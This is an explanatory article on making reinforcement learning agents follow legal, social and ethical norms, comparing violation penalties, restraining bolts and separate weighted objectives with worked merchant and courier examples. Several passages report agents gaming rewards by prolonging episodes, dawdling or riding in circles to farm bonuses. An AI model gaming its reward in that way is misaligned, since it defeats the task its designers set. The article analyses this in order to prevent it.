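# Teaching social, legal and ethical norms to reinforcement learning agents: penalties and separate objectives

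## What does it mean for a learning agent to follow a norm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and parts of self-driving cars. Because the agent optimises only the reward, it will break a law, a custom or a moral duty whenever doing so increases that reward. For about a decade, researchers have tried to make such agents follow norms, meaning rules about how an agent ought to behave, without making them worse at their task.

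Designers commonly teach norms to a learning agent in one of two ways. They can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent breaks a norm, or they can treat each norm as a separate objective alongside the task and decide how much each objective counts. How much these approaches differ is less obvious than it looks, and explaining why takes a little mathematics.

### Rewards, policies and Q-values

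Researchers model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $Pr(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ that assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In the "model-free" setting, which most of the work on norms assumes, the agent does not know these probabilities, so it has to explore.

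A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To say that one policy beats another, one needs a measure of success over time, and the usual measure is the return:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}, s_{t+i+1})$$

The formula adds up all rewards from time $t$ onward, multiplying a reward $i$ steps ahead by $\gamma^i$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away counts for about 35 now. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. It also applies to penalties, so a violation far in the future counts less than the same violation on the next move.

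The Q-function gives the average return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

An agent that had the Q-function of the best policy would need no further planning. It could look up the available actions and take the one with the highest number. Q-learning is a method for estimating those numbers from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects the entry it has just used:

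$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The bracket measures how wrong the old estimate was. It is the reward $r$ just received, plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that error is added to the table entry. Suppose the old entry is 10, the reward is −1, the best next entry is 20, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The reward plus the discounted value is 17, so the entry moves halfway from 10 to 17, to 13.5. During training the agent also sometimes picks a random action, because otherwise it would never try options that its early estimates undervalue. In large worlds the table is too big to store, so deep reinforcement learning replaces it with a neural network.

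### The travelling merchant

Several experiments on norms use a small simulated game called the Travelling Merchant. Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci and Agata Ciabattoni built it in 2022 by adding to an older resource-gathering game. Neufeld's doctoral dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), sets out the rules at length. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives the fullest map.

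The agent is a merchant that has to cross a grid from its home square to a market. On squares with trees or rocks, it can use the action *extract* to gather wood or ore to sell. Other squares are dangerous, because bandits attack anyone who enters. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means unloading its whole inventory. It can also try to escape, but in this version that always fails. The merchant can't step back onto the square it just left. It earns reward for gathering resources and for unloading them at the market, but loses points for unloading them anywhere else, including when it negotiates with bandits. The merchant must cross one dangerous square to reach the market. It can avoid a second, but the path through it has more resources. With no norms, after 3,000 training episodes (complete runs of the game), the agent settles on the route with the most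 resources and fights in the dangerous squares.

Each state also has labels for the kind of square the merchant is on, whether bandits are attacking, whether the sun is down, and what is in its inventory. Norms for the merchant refer to these labels and to its actions.

### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions and deadlines

A norm can come from law, social convention or ethics. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives an example of each: legally, you ought to stop at a red light; socially, you ought to stay in the right lane when you are not passing; and ethically, you ought to help an injured person. The lane rule is also law in many countries, but the classification matters little because the technical methods are the same for all three kinds of norm.

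The basic form of a norm is the conditional obligation $O(\alpha \mid \beta)$, which means "$\alpha$ is obligatory when $\beta$". For example, the obligation to stop at a red light is $O(\text{stop} \mid \text{red light})$. A prohibition is an obligation to refrain, so $F(\alpha \mid \beta)$ is shorthand for $O(\neg\alpha \mid \beta)$. An unconditional norm is one whose condition always holds.

In this literature, permissions, $P(\alpha \mid \beta)$, serve as exceptions that lift an obligation or prohibition that would otherwise apply. Neufeld uses the traffic rule that a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. The permission is an exception to the prohibition only if turning right counts as proceeding, which has to be stated separately. Logicians call such "counts as" statements constitutive norms, in contrast to regulative norms, which govern what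 an agent does. An agent cannot violate a permission, so a driver who waits at the light when a safe right turn is available breaks no rule.

Some norms extend over time. A punctual obligation applies at each moment when its condition holds, such as wearing a helmet whenever you ride a bicycle. A maintenance obligation starts with a trigger and requires the agent to keep something true until a deadline: from the moment a driver enters a tunnel, say, the headlights stay on until the exit. An achievement obligation also has a trigger and a deadline, but the agent satisfies it by bringing something about once in between. (The vocabulary has shifted. In the 2023 dissertation, "maintenance obligation" means what the later papers call punctual.) A set of norms that apply together, and may interact or collide, is a normative system. The merchant studies by Neufeld and colleagues supply a specimen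 of most kinds:

| Rule for the merchant | Kind of norm | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enter a dangerous square | Prohibition | $F(\text{at danger})$ |
| If bandits attack you there, unload your goods | Contrary-to-duty obligation | $O(\text{unload} \mid \text{at danger} \wedge \text{attack})$ |
| Do not extract wood from trees | Conditional prohibition | $F(\text{extract} \mid \text{at tree})$ |
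| You may extract wood if you are carrying none | Permission as exception | $P(\text{extract} \mid \text{at tree} \wedge \neg\text{has wood})$ |
| Once you are at home, visit the market before sunset | Achievement obligation with deadline | $O^{A}_{\text{sundown}}(\text{at market} \mid \text{at home})$ |

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. In a game, they are readily available. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this assumption would be strong in many real-world problems, and suggest that another technique, such as object detection from images, could supply the labels there.

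A contrary-to-duty obligation, in the second row of the table, is a duty that arises only because the agent has broken another norm. The textbook case is Forrester's paradox of 1984, which has three premises: you ought not to murder; if you murder, you ought to murder gently; you do murder. The sensible conclusion is that you ought to murder gently, a duty you have only because you are violating the first norm. Researchers in deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, have struggled with such cases for decades, and the field's standard system cannot handle them.

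Neufeld distinguishes two readings of such duties. On the compensatory reading, doing the secondary duty makes up for the breach, as in many legal arrangements, so the merchant may enter bandit country as often as it likes provided it hands over its goods. On the sub-ideal reading, entering is still wrong, and handing over the goods only prevents a second violation. The 2024 merchant experiments use the sub-ideal reading, so a compliant merchant avoids dangerous squares where possible and unloads its goods when it has to enter one.

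### How a norm differs from a safety constraint

Safe reinforcement learning, an older and larger field, trains agents to pursue a goal while respecting safety constraints. Some norms, such as "do not hit pedestrians", also work as safety constraints. But unlike a constraint, which the agent's behaviour must actually satisfy, a norm describes how the agent should ideally behave. A norm remains in force after the agent breaks it and still affects what the agent should do next.

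On the merchant's map, the only way to the market crosses a dangerous square. If "do not enter a dangerous square" is a strict constraint, no journey to the market is acceptable. If it is a norm, a journey with one violation is better than a journey with two, though every journey is imperfect. One norm can also override another. Speeding is generally wrong, but a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed.

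Contrary-to-duty obligations bring out the difference most sharply, and here one can watch a constraint language fail. Safety engineers often write constraints in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" ($\square$), "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Let $d$ stand for being in danger under attack and $u$ for unloading. The obvious translation of the merchant's two rules is

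$$\square \neg d \ \wedge\ \square (d \rightarrow u)$$

that is, "never be in danger under attack, and always, if you are, unload". If the left half is true, $d$ never happens, and the right half is then true automatically. So the whole formula is equivalent to $\square \neg d$, and the rule about unloading has dropped out. For a merchant who is already under attack the formula is false whatever it does next, and unloading looks no better than fighting. Neufeld and colleagues avoid this by keeping the norms apart, each with its own violation condition and its own penalty.

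Neufeld argues that no operator of linear temporal logic can mean "it is obligatory that". Suppose there were such an operator, true of exactly those histories that comply with the obligation. Its negation would mean that the thing is not obligatory, which is a permission. No history can violate a permission, so every history would satisfy the negation. A history that complies with the obligation would then satisfy both the operator and its negation, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes that the formula must express the obligation itself. Much of the later work rejects this assumption and settles for a formula that picks out the compliant histories or the violations. Guido Governatori had earlier doubted that temporal logic can represent norms, while Natasha Alechina and colleagues held that it can. Neufeld attributes their disagreement largely to what each side meant by representing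 a norm.

### Several rewards at once

An agent with a job and some norms has more than one thing to do well. The natural bookkeeping is a reward vector, a list with one reward function for each objective:

$$\vec{R} = [R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n]$$

Each policy then has a list of values as well, and two policies may be hard to rank, since one merchant earns more and another breaks fewer rules. The simplest way to force a ranking is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization. The designer picks a weight $w_i$ for each objective, multiplies and adds:

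$$\vec{w} \cdot \vec{R} = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots + w_n R_n$$

The agent can learn a separate Q-function for every objective and, in each state, take the action whose weighted sum of Q-values is highest.

In 2025 Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, applied this to norms (MORL is short for multi-objective reinforcement learning). Each norm gets a reward function that yields −1 when the agent violates it and 0 otherwise, and the original task keeps the weight 1. Writing $V_i$ for a violation of norm $i$ (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and $r_i$ for that norm's weight, the sum comes out as

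$$\vec{w} \cdot \vec{R} = R - r_1 V_1 - r_2 V_2 - \dots - r_N V_N$$

Combining the separate objectives in a weighted sum gives the task reward minus a fixed penalty for each violation. Each norm's weight is the size of its penalty, so once the weights are fixed, penalties and separate objectives define the same problem with the same best policies. Suppose a merchant agent earns 50 points for cutting a protected tree and breaks one norm by doing so. If the norm's weight is 40, the agent still gains 10 points, so it cuts the tree. If the weight is 60, it would lose 10 points by cutting.

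The penalty approach keeps a single reward signal and subtracts an amount from it when the agent violates a norm. This requires a way to detect violations and a way to set the size of each penalty. The normative restraining bolt of 2024, an add-on to the agent, detects violations with logical formulas, and the designer finds the penalties by trial and error. Any standard learning algorithm can then run on the altered reward without modification, which is a large practical advantage. But the agent learns one set of Q-values that combines task rewards and penalties, so a designer who later wants a different penalty must train the agent again.

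With separate objectives, the designer keeps the task and each norm apart during learning, which means the agent must learn and store more estimates. The designer can then see how much of an action's value comes from the task and how much from each norm, and can temporarily set a norm's weight to zero. The designer can also calculate weights from a ranking of the norms instead of guessing them, or combine the objectives with a rule other than a weighted sum. One such rule is a lexicographic ordering, a strict ranking in which a lower objective counts only among policies that are best on every higher one.

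### Stating norms and learning them

Both approaches start from norms that somebody has already stated. Inferring norms from human behaviour or feedback is a different task, and much of the early literature was about that task.

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) assumed a single true ethical utility function that is part of the hidden state of the world. The agent gathers evidence about it while acting. In one of their toy problems, *Cake or Death*, baking a cake earns 1 if the hidden state is "cake", killing earns 3 if it is "death", and everything else earns nothing. An optimal policy counts the information an action brings as part of its value, so it can be worth taking extra steps to find out what is right. They argued against fixed rules because an agent cannot reason about conditions nobody encoded, and written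 principles may fail in new situations. Exact solutions to problems of this type are intractable when the horizon is finite and uncomputable when it is infinite, so in practice they have to be approximated.

Wu and Lin (2017) raised a more practical objection in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Listing every ethical situation and assigning each a reward takes a great deal of work, if it is possible at all, and the list becomes outdated as circumstances change. They proposed deriving the extra rewards from records of ordinary human behaviour, assuming that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. The agent receives a penalty when it favours an action more than people do and people almost never take that action. It receives a bonus when people strongly favour an action that it neglects.

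In one test, a robot had to cross a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. The room held sixteen babies, five of them crying, and the robot's own reward did not depend on them. With the added rewards, the robot learned to go around the quiet babies and comfort crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the "humans" in the data did. Those humans, however, were simulated random walkers that followed these two rules with probability 0.95. The experiment could not test the assumption that behaviour data contain the right norms, because the norms had been built into the data.

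Critics of learning from behaviour challenge that assumption. Neufeld objects that enough demonstrations may be hard to collect, that nobody has proposed a way to verify that they show ethical conduct, and that people seem to hold machines to different standards from themselves. A learned reward function is also hard to inspect when something goes wrong, whereas anyone can read a stated norm and check whether the agent broke it. But stated norms don't help with rules nobody thought to write down, and nobody has answered Abel and colleagues or Wu and Lin on that point.

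Penalties for stated norms are at least as old as this other line of work. Neufeld traces them to a 2015 paper in which agents lost reward for breaking conditional obligations and prohibitions, with a set probability of enforcement. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) is the fullest survey of what followed, a systematic review of work published before January 2024. A keyword search of seven databases gave 605 hits. The number of papers left after filtering is unclear, because it is 62 in the introduction and 48 in the section on method. The number of papers per year has risen since 2020 and peaked in 2023, and changing the reward function is by far the most common way to make an agent behave ethically.

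Vishwanath and colleagues see two main patterns in how single agents incorporate ethics, and a third that concerns groups of agents and their common benefit. In the first, the agent has ethical objectives in addition to its task. In the second, ethics acts as a constraint, so good behaviour earns no extra reward but bad behaviour may be penalised. They use "constraint" more loosely than we did above, because they include penalties, and an agent that faces a penalty can still choose to break the rule. They would like researchers to treat the usefulness of both techniques as settled and turn to how objectives and constraints can represent ethics. Their material could hardly show which technique works better, because few teams shared a test environment and most compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethics, not with a rival method.

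## How does a penalty make an agent follow a norm?

Before a designer can penalise a violation, a program has to detect it. For the rule "do not enter a dangerous square", the merchant's present state is enough, because it includes the square the merchant is on. For the rule "once you are at home, visit the market before sunset", the program also needs to know what happened earlier. Suppose two merchants are on the same square with the same goods at sunset, but only one of them visited the market that day. The other has broken the rule, but their present states are identical, so a reward function that depends only on the present state and action gives both merchants the same reward for the same action.

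The lack of memory also makes the rule harder to obey. At a fork in the road, the best direction depends on whether the merchant has already been to the market, but its Q-table has only one entry for each direction at that fork. Storing the whole history of every episode would work poorly, because Q-learning improves its estimates through repetition and long histories almost never repeat. The agent instead needs a short record of the parts of the past that matter to the norm.

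### From a formula to a reward

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) shows how to produce such a record automatically. A restraining bolt, named after the device that limits what droids can do in Star Wars, is a list of pairs $(\varphi_i, r_i)$. Each $\varphi_i$ is a logical formula that describes desirable histories, and $r_i$ is the reward for satisfying it.

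The designer writes the formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is the sequence of labels from an episode, with one set of labels for each step. LTLf has the same operators as ordinary linear temporal logic, but it applies to histories that end, so a program can check a formula against everything that has happened so far. The sunset rule becomes

$$\square(\text{at home} \rightarrow (\text{at market} \; \mathcal{R} \; \neg\text{sundown}))$$

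The operator $\mathcal{R}$, "release", requires its right-hand side to stay true up to and including the moment its left-hand side becomes true. So whenever the merchant is at home, it must be daylight from then until the merchant reaches the market.

Standard software then converts the formula into a finite automaton, which is a fixed list of states with a table of moves between them. At each step the automaton takes in the current labels and moves to another state or stays where it is. Some states are "accepting", and the automaton is in one of them exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula. Three states are enough for the sunset rule:

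| State | Situation | Next moves |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | No trip to the market is due | At home in daylight: to Pending. At home after sundown: to Broken |
| Pending | The merchant has been at home and has not yet reached the market | At the market in daylight: to Idle. Sundown: to Broken |
| Broken | The sun went down first | None |

Idle and Pending are accepting states, and Broken is not.

Next, the designer adds the automaton's state to the agent's own. The Q-table now has separate entries for "at the fork, Pending" and "at the fork, Idle", so the agent can learn to head for the market in one case and gather more wood in the other. One three-state automaton triples the number of states in the table, and two multiply it by nine. In the worst case, an automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of its formula, but rules as short as the merchant's need only a few states.

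Finally, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus $r_i$ for every automaton that is in an accepting state after the step. If $q_i'$ is the new state of automaton $i$ and $F_i$ is its set of accepting states, the total is

$$R' = R + \sum_{i:\, q_i' \in F_i} r_i$$

This reward depends only on the enlarged state and the action, so the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning works without modification. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the original one, in which rewards depend on history.

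An agent can follow a norm without understanding it or even perceiving the things it is about. In one test by De Giacomo and colleagues, a simulated robot served drinks and snacks at a party. It could sense where the items and people were, but not who anyone was or what they had already received. The bolt had its own sensors for identity, age and items received, and its formula required one drink and one snack for every guest and no alcohol for minors. The robot received only the automaton's state and the extra reward. With two guests, it found a policy that met the specification after about a minute of simulation. In another test, they attached the same bolt to two players of the video game *Breakout*, one of which could fire at bricks as well as bounce the ball. Both learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

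A restraining bolt only gives the agent an incentive to satisfy the formulas. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will satisfy them, either during training or after it. They point out that a designer can write a formula that no available behaviour would satisfy.

### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

In those tests the formula described a task, and the episode ended as soon as the agent had completed it or could no longer do so. Most norms are never completed. For example, "Do not extract wood from trees", written $\square(\text{at tree} \rightarrow \neg\text{extract})$, is satisfied before the merchant has seen a tree, so its automaton starts in an accepting state and stays there until the merchant cuts one. If the agent earns a reward at every accepting step, it can earn more by taking more steps.

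When Neufeld and colleagues rewarded compliance in this way, their agents prolonged the episodes and got stuck in cycles. Their 2024 paper explains the problem with a small map containing one rock, one tree, one dangerous square and a market. Extracting a resource earns 50 points, and each resource unloaded at the market earns 100. The bolt pays $r$ for every step that complies with the ban on extracting wood. The merchant starts in the dangerous square, and they compare three policies. The lawful merchant ($\pi_1$) takes only ore to market. The lawbreaker ($\pi_2$) takes ore and wood. The dawdler ($\pi_3$) stays in the dangerous square and makes 15 hopeless attempts to escape, after which it loses 50 points and the episode ends. Their values are:

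$$V^{\pi_1} = 50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i$$

$$V^{\pi_2} = 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i - r\gamma^4$$

$$V^{\pi_3} = r\sum_{i=0}^{14}\gamma^i - 50\gamma^{15}$$

The exponents are the times at which things happen: ore at step 2, wood at step 4, the market at step 10. To make the merchant leave the tree alone, the designer needs $V^{\pi_1} > V^{\pi_2}$. Most terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving

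$$r\gamma^4 - 50\gamma^4 - 100\gamma^{10} > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r > 50 + 100\gamma^6$$

The wood is worth 50 points at once and another 100 six steps later, so the reward for complying, $r$, has to exceed the discounted total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $r$ must be above 103.14.

The designer also needs $V^{\pi_1} > V^{\pi_3}$, or the merchant will never leave the dangerous square. The dawdler collects $r$ on five more steps than the lawful merchant does, so the condition is

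$$50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + 50\gamma^{15} > r\left(\gamma^{10} + \gamma^{11} + \gamma^{12} + \gamma^{13} + \gamma^{14}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the left side is 85.66 and the bracket on the right is 1.428, so $r$ must be below 59.99. But $r$ must also be above 103.14, so no value of $r$ meets both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned $\gamma$ to the main task.

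The lower bound depends on a detail of the second formula, in which cutting the tree costs the lawbreaker only one step's reward. In the original restraining bolt, an automaton for "never extract wood" can't return to its accepting state once it has left. The lawbreaker would then lose $r$ on all six steps from step 4 to step 9, and the lower bound would fall to $103.14 / (1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^5)$, or about 22.0. Any reward between 22.1 and 59.9 would then work. But no reward would work if the merchant could stay in the dangerous square for ever and never lose the 50 points, because it would prefer to do so at any $r$ above 21.6. The exact figures depend on how the designer sets up the bolt, but the incentive to dawdle grows with the time available.

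De Giacomo and colleagues also allowed the restraining bolt to give a single reward at the end of the episode. On this map, a final reward of 200 would make the lawful journey the best of the three. But once the merchant had cut down one tree, it would have lost the reward and would have no reason to spare the next tree.

The problem can also arise outside norm learning. *When LLM Reward Design Fails (2026)*, which deals with rewards generated by language models, warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending.

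### Penalising violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues turned the method upside down. Their normative restraining bolt attaches a negative reward to a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks a norm. They call such a formula a violation specification. If the designer already has a formula for compliance, negating it gives the violation specification, and in the automaton this swaps the accepting and non-accepting states. For the sunset rule, Broken is now the only accepting state. The agent's total reward becomes

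$$R' = R - \sum_{i:\, q_i' \in F_i} r_i$$

and as long as the agent breaks no norm, it receives exactly its ordinary reward.

On the small map, this change removes the incentive to dawdle because the step-by-step rewards disappear from all three values. The lawful journey is worth 75.4 points and dawdling is worth −10.3, whatever the penalty. The lawbreaker's journey is worth 143.0 points minus $r\gamma^4$, so the penalty still has to exceed 103.14 to make the lawful journey worth more, but it no longer has an upper limit.

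Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 to reduce deontic logic to the logic of necessity and possibility. Smiley (1963), in *Relative necessity*, states Anderson's definition in terms of a sanction: an action is forbidden if doing it entails the sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. Lobovikov, in *A New (Non-Andersonian) Attitude*, gives the formula, which with $N$ for "necessarily" and $S$ for the sanction is

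$$Op \leftrightarrow N(\neg p \rightarrow S)$$

For Anderson, $p$ is obligatory if and only if failing to do $p$ necessarily brings the sanction $S$. The normative restraining bolt uses the same idea, with a penalty in place of $S$. Anderson left the sanction unspecified, but a penalty has a definite size and may be too small to deter the agent.

Each kind of norm has its own violation specification. In the table, $\Diamond$ means "eventually", and $a \,\mathcal{U}\, b$ ("$a$ until $b$") means that $b$ happens at some point and $a$ holds at every step before it.

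| Norm | Violation specification | When it becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation $O(\alpha \mid \beta)$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$ | The condition holds and the agent does not do what it requires |
| Maintenance obligation $O^{M}_{\delta}(\alpha \mid \beta)$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\delta \,\mathcal{U}\, \neg\alpha))$ | After the trigger, $\alpha$ fails before the deadline has passed |
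| Achievement obligation $O^{A}_{\delta}(\alpha \mid \beta)$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha \,\mathcal{U}\, \delta))$ | After the trigger, the deadline arrives and $\alpha$ has not happened |

The formulas also settle borderline cases. Under the achievement formula, a merchant that reaches the market at the same step the sun goes down is too late. Under the maintenance formula, a driver who has to keep the headlights on until the tunnel exit must still have them on at the exit.

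In the 2019 version, formulas could refer only to features of the world. Neufeld and colleagues also let them refer to the agent's actions, since many norms require or forbid an action regardless of its result. One such norm is the merchant's duty to unload its goods when bandits attack.

### Repeated violations and exceptions

An "eventually" formula creates its own difficulty. Once $\beta \wedge \neg\alpha$ has happened, the formula remains satisfied forever, so the automaton would stay in its accepting state. The agent would then receive the penalty on every remaining step, however well it behaved, and a second violation would not increase the total.

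Neufeld and colleagues solve this by resetting the automaton after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. A merchant that fails to reach the market before sunset is penalized once, and the automaton returns to Idle. For maintenance obligations, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation. A driver who switches the headlights off in the tunnel is therefore penalized at every step until they are back on. If the automaton returned to its initial state instead, it would no longer record that the car was in the tunnel, and the driver could go on in the dark without further penalty. The 2024 paper added resetting to the basic method, and in 2025 Neufeld and colleagues built it into the definition of the enlarged decision process.

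For permissions, they use a reward that cancels a penalty. Take a prohibition $F(\alpha \mid \beta_1)$ with a penalty of $r$, and a permission to do $\alpha$ when $\beta_2$ also holds. The bolt contains two entries:

$$\left(\Diamond(\alpha \wedge \beta_1),\; -r\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\Diamond(\alpha \wedge \beta_1 \wedge \beta_2),\; +r\right)$$

If the agent does $\alpha$ in the permitted circumstances, both formulas become true at the same step and the two amounts add up to zero. An agent that doesn't use the permission neither gains nor loses. The designer has to keep the two amounts equal in size, though. If someone raised the penalty from 100 to 150 without changing the reward for the exception, the agent would lose 50 points for every permitted act. Raising only the reward would let the agent earn points for doing what the general rule forbids.

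### Three sets of norms for the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on the full Travelling Merchant map, training the agent for 5,000 episodes under each of three normative systems. They chose the penalties by trial and error.

The first system, called "pacifist", prohibits entering dangerous squares, with a penalty of 5, and obliges the merchant to unload its goods if bandits attack it there, with a penalty of 120. In this test the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous square. The trained merchant entered that square and unloaded its goods. It went around another dangerous square that it could avoid, although the way through offered more resources.

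The duty to unload is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and this case shows why such a duty needs its own penalty. The merchant loses 5 points for a step under attack if it unloads and 125 if it does anything else, so it still has a reason to unload after it has broken the prohibition. If the designer instead joined both rules into one formula with one penalty, the duty to unload would drop out, as the previous section explained. Only "never be in a dangerous square" would remain, and a merchant under attack would fight to keep its goods. If the designer penalised only the failure to unload, the merchant could enter bandit country without penalty as long as it gave up its goods each time, which is the compensatory reading of the duty.

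The resets matter here too, because without them the merchant would have kept losing 5 points per step after its first, unavoidable violation, whichever way it went. Entering another dangerous square would have added no further penalty, and Neufeld and colleagues note that the merchant would then have ignored the prohibition.

A penalty of 5 is small compared with the 50 or 100 points used in the other two tests. It was probably enough because a merchant that unloads under attack also loses its cargo, so the duty to unload already gives the agent a reason to avoid dangerous squares. The study includes no run with that duty alone, so we can't tell how much of the detour was due to the prohibition.

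Under the "environmentally friendly" system, the merchant loses 100 points for extracting wood but gets them back if it was carrying no wood. The trained merchant extracted wood once and left the other trees alone. The "early" system contains only the obligation to visit the market before sunset, and the merchant loses 50 points if it fails to do so. The trained merchant gave up its usual route for a shorter, less profitable one and arrived in time.

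These tests show that a few formulas can express norms that a plain safety constraint cannot handle, and that ordinary Q-learning can find behaviour that complies with them. However, Neufeld and colleagues show only one path on one map for each system, after tuning the penalties for that map. They do not report how often the agent fails or how much the penalties could change before its behaviour changed. A later version of the bolt calculates the penalties from a ranking of the norms, and Neufeld et al. (2026) have since combined the method with neural networks in the game *Pac-Man*.

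### Two meanings of "shaping"

Researchers often describe extra rewards of this kind as "shaping" the agent's behaviour, and Wu and Lin called their method "ethics shaping". But in reinforcement learning, "reward shaping" usually refers to extra rewards that help an agent learn its original task faster, and designers usually want these rewards to leave the best policy unchanged.

Careless shaping can change the task. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To guide it, a designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment with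 a similar result, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. The dawdling merchant can also collect a bonus indefinitely without finishing its task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

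$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns points, and moving back loses them again. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every route from the same starting point. The extra reward therefore can't change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states this guarantee for potentials that do not change over time. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy for the original task unless the designer knows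 more about the environment.

A norm penalty is meant to change the merchant's best policy. Without norms, the best policy on the small map is to cut the tree, and the designer wants the merchant to stop doing so. To have any effect, the penalty has to depend on the route the merchant takes. If it had the potential-based form, the merchant would receive the same total penalty whether it cut the tree or not, and it would go on cutting.

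A designer can combine penalties that change which policy is best with a potential-based reward that helps the agent find that policy sooner. De Giacomo and colleagues did something similar, speeding up training by giving the agent part of its reward in advance, as the automaton moved closer to accepting.

An agent can still do harm while it is learning, even if the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents with a limited view to find a gap in a wall or a line of lava and reach a goal beyond it. In 20 runs with a bonus that rewarded progress but never penalized retreat, no agent learned the task. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal leaves the best policy unchanged, but agents trained with it died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. The potential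 was zero where an episode ended and negative everywhere else, so stepping into the lava earned extra reward, just as stepping onto the goal did.

Agents trained with norm penalties violate norms early in training because they learn about the penalties by incurring them. De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator and then used the finished policy in the real world, so that violations during training harmed nobody.

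## How large should a penalty be?

On the small merchant map, the penalty for cutting the tree has to exceed 103.14 points. Neufeld and colleagues could calculate that figure because they knew every step of both journeys. Designers rarely know that much, so they usually pick a penalty, train the agent, look at what it does and try again. Researchers have automated this search for *Pac-Man*.

### What the threshold depends on

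Suppose a courier robot earns 100 points for a delivery. The lawful route takes 10 steps. A shortcut takes 5 but crosses private ground at step 2, which breaks a norm and brings a penalty $p$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the routes are worth

$$V_{\text{lawful}} = 100\gamma^{10} \approx 34.9, \qquad V_{\text{shortcut}} = 100\gamma^{5} - p\gamma^{2} \approx 59.0 - 0.81p$$

The lawful route is worth more when

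$$p > 100\left(\gamma^{3} - \gamma^{8}\right) \approx 29.9$$

With a penalty of 25 the robot trespasses on every delivery, and with a penalty of 35 it never does. The threshold moves whenever the task or the surroundings change:

| Change to the example | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9 |
| The delivery pays 200 | 59.7 |
| The lawful route takes 20 steps | 57.9 |
| The shortcut breaks the norm at step 4 | 36.9 |
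| The shortcut breaks the norm only one time in ten | 298.5 |
| No discounting | 0 |
| No discounting, and every step costs 1 point | 5 |

Trespassing is equally wrong in every row. A designer who doubles the delivery reward to speed up training could therefore make a previously sufficient penalty too small without changing the norm.

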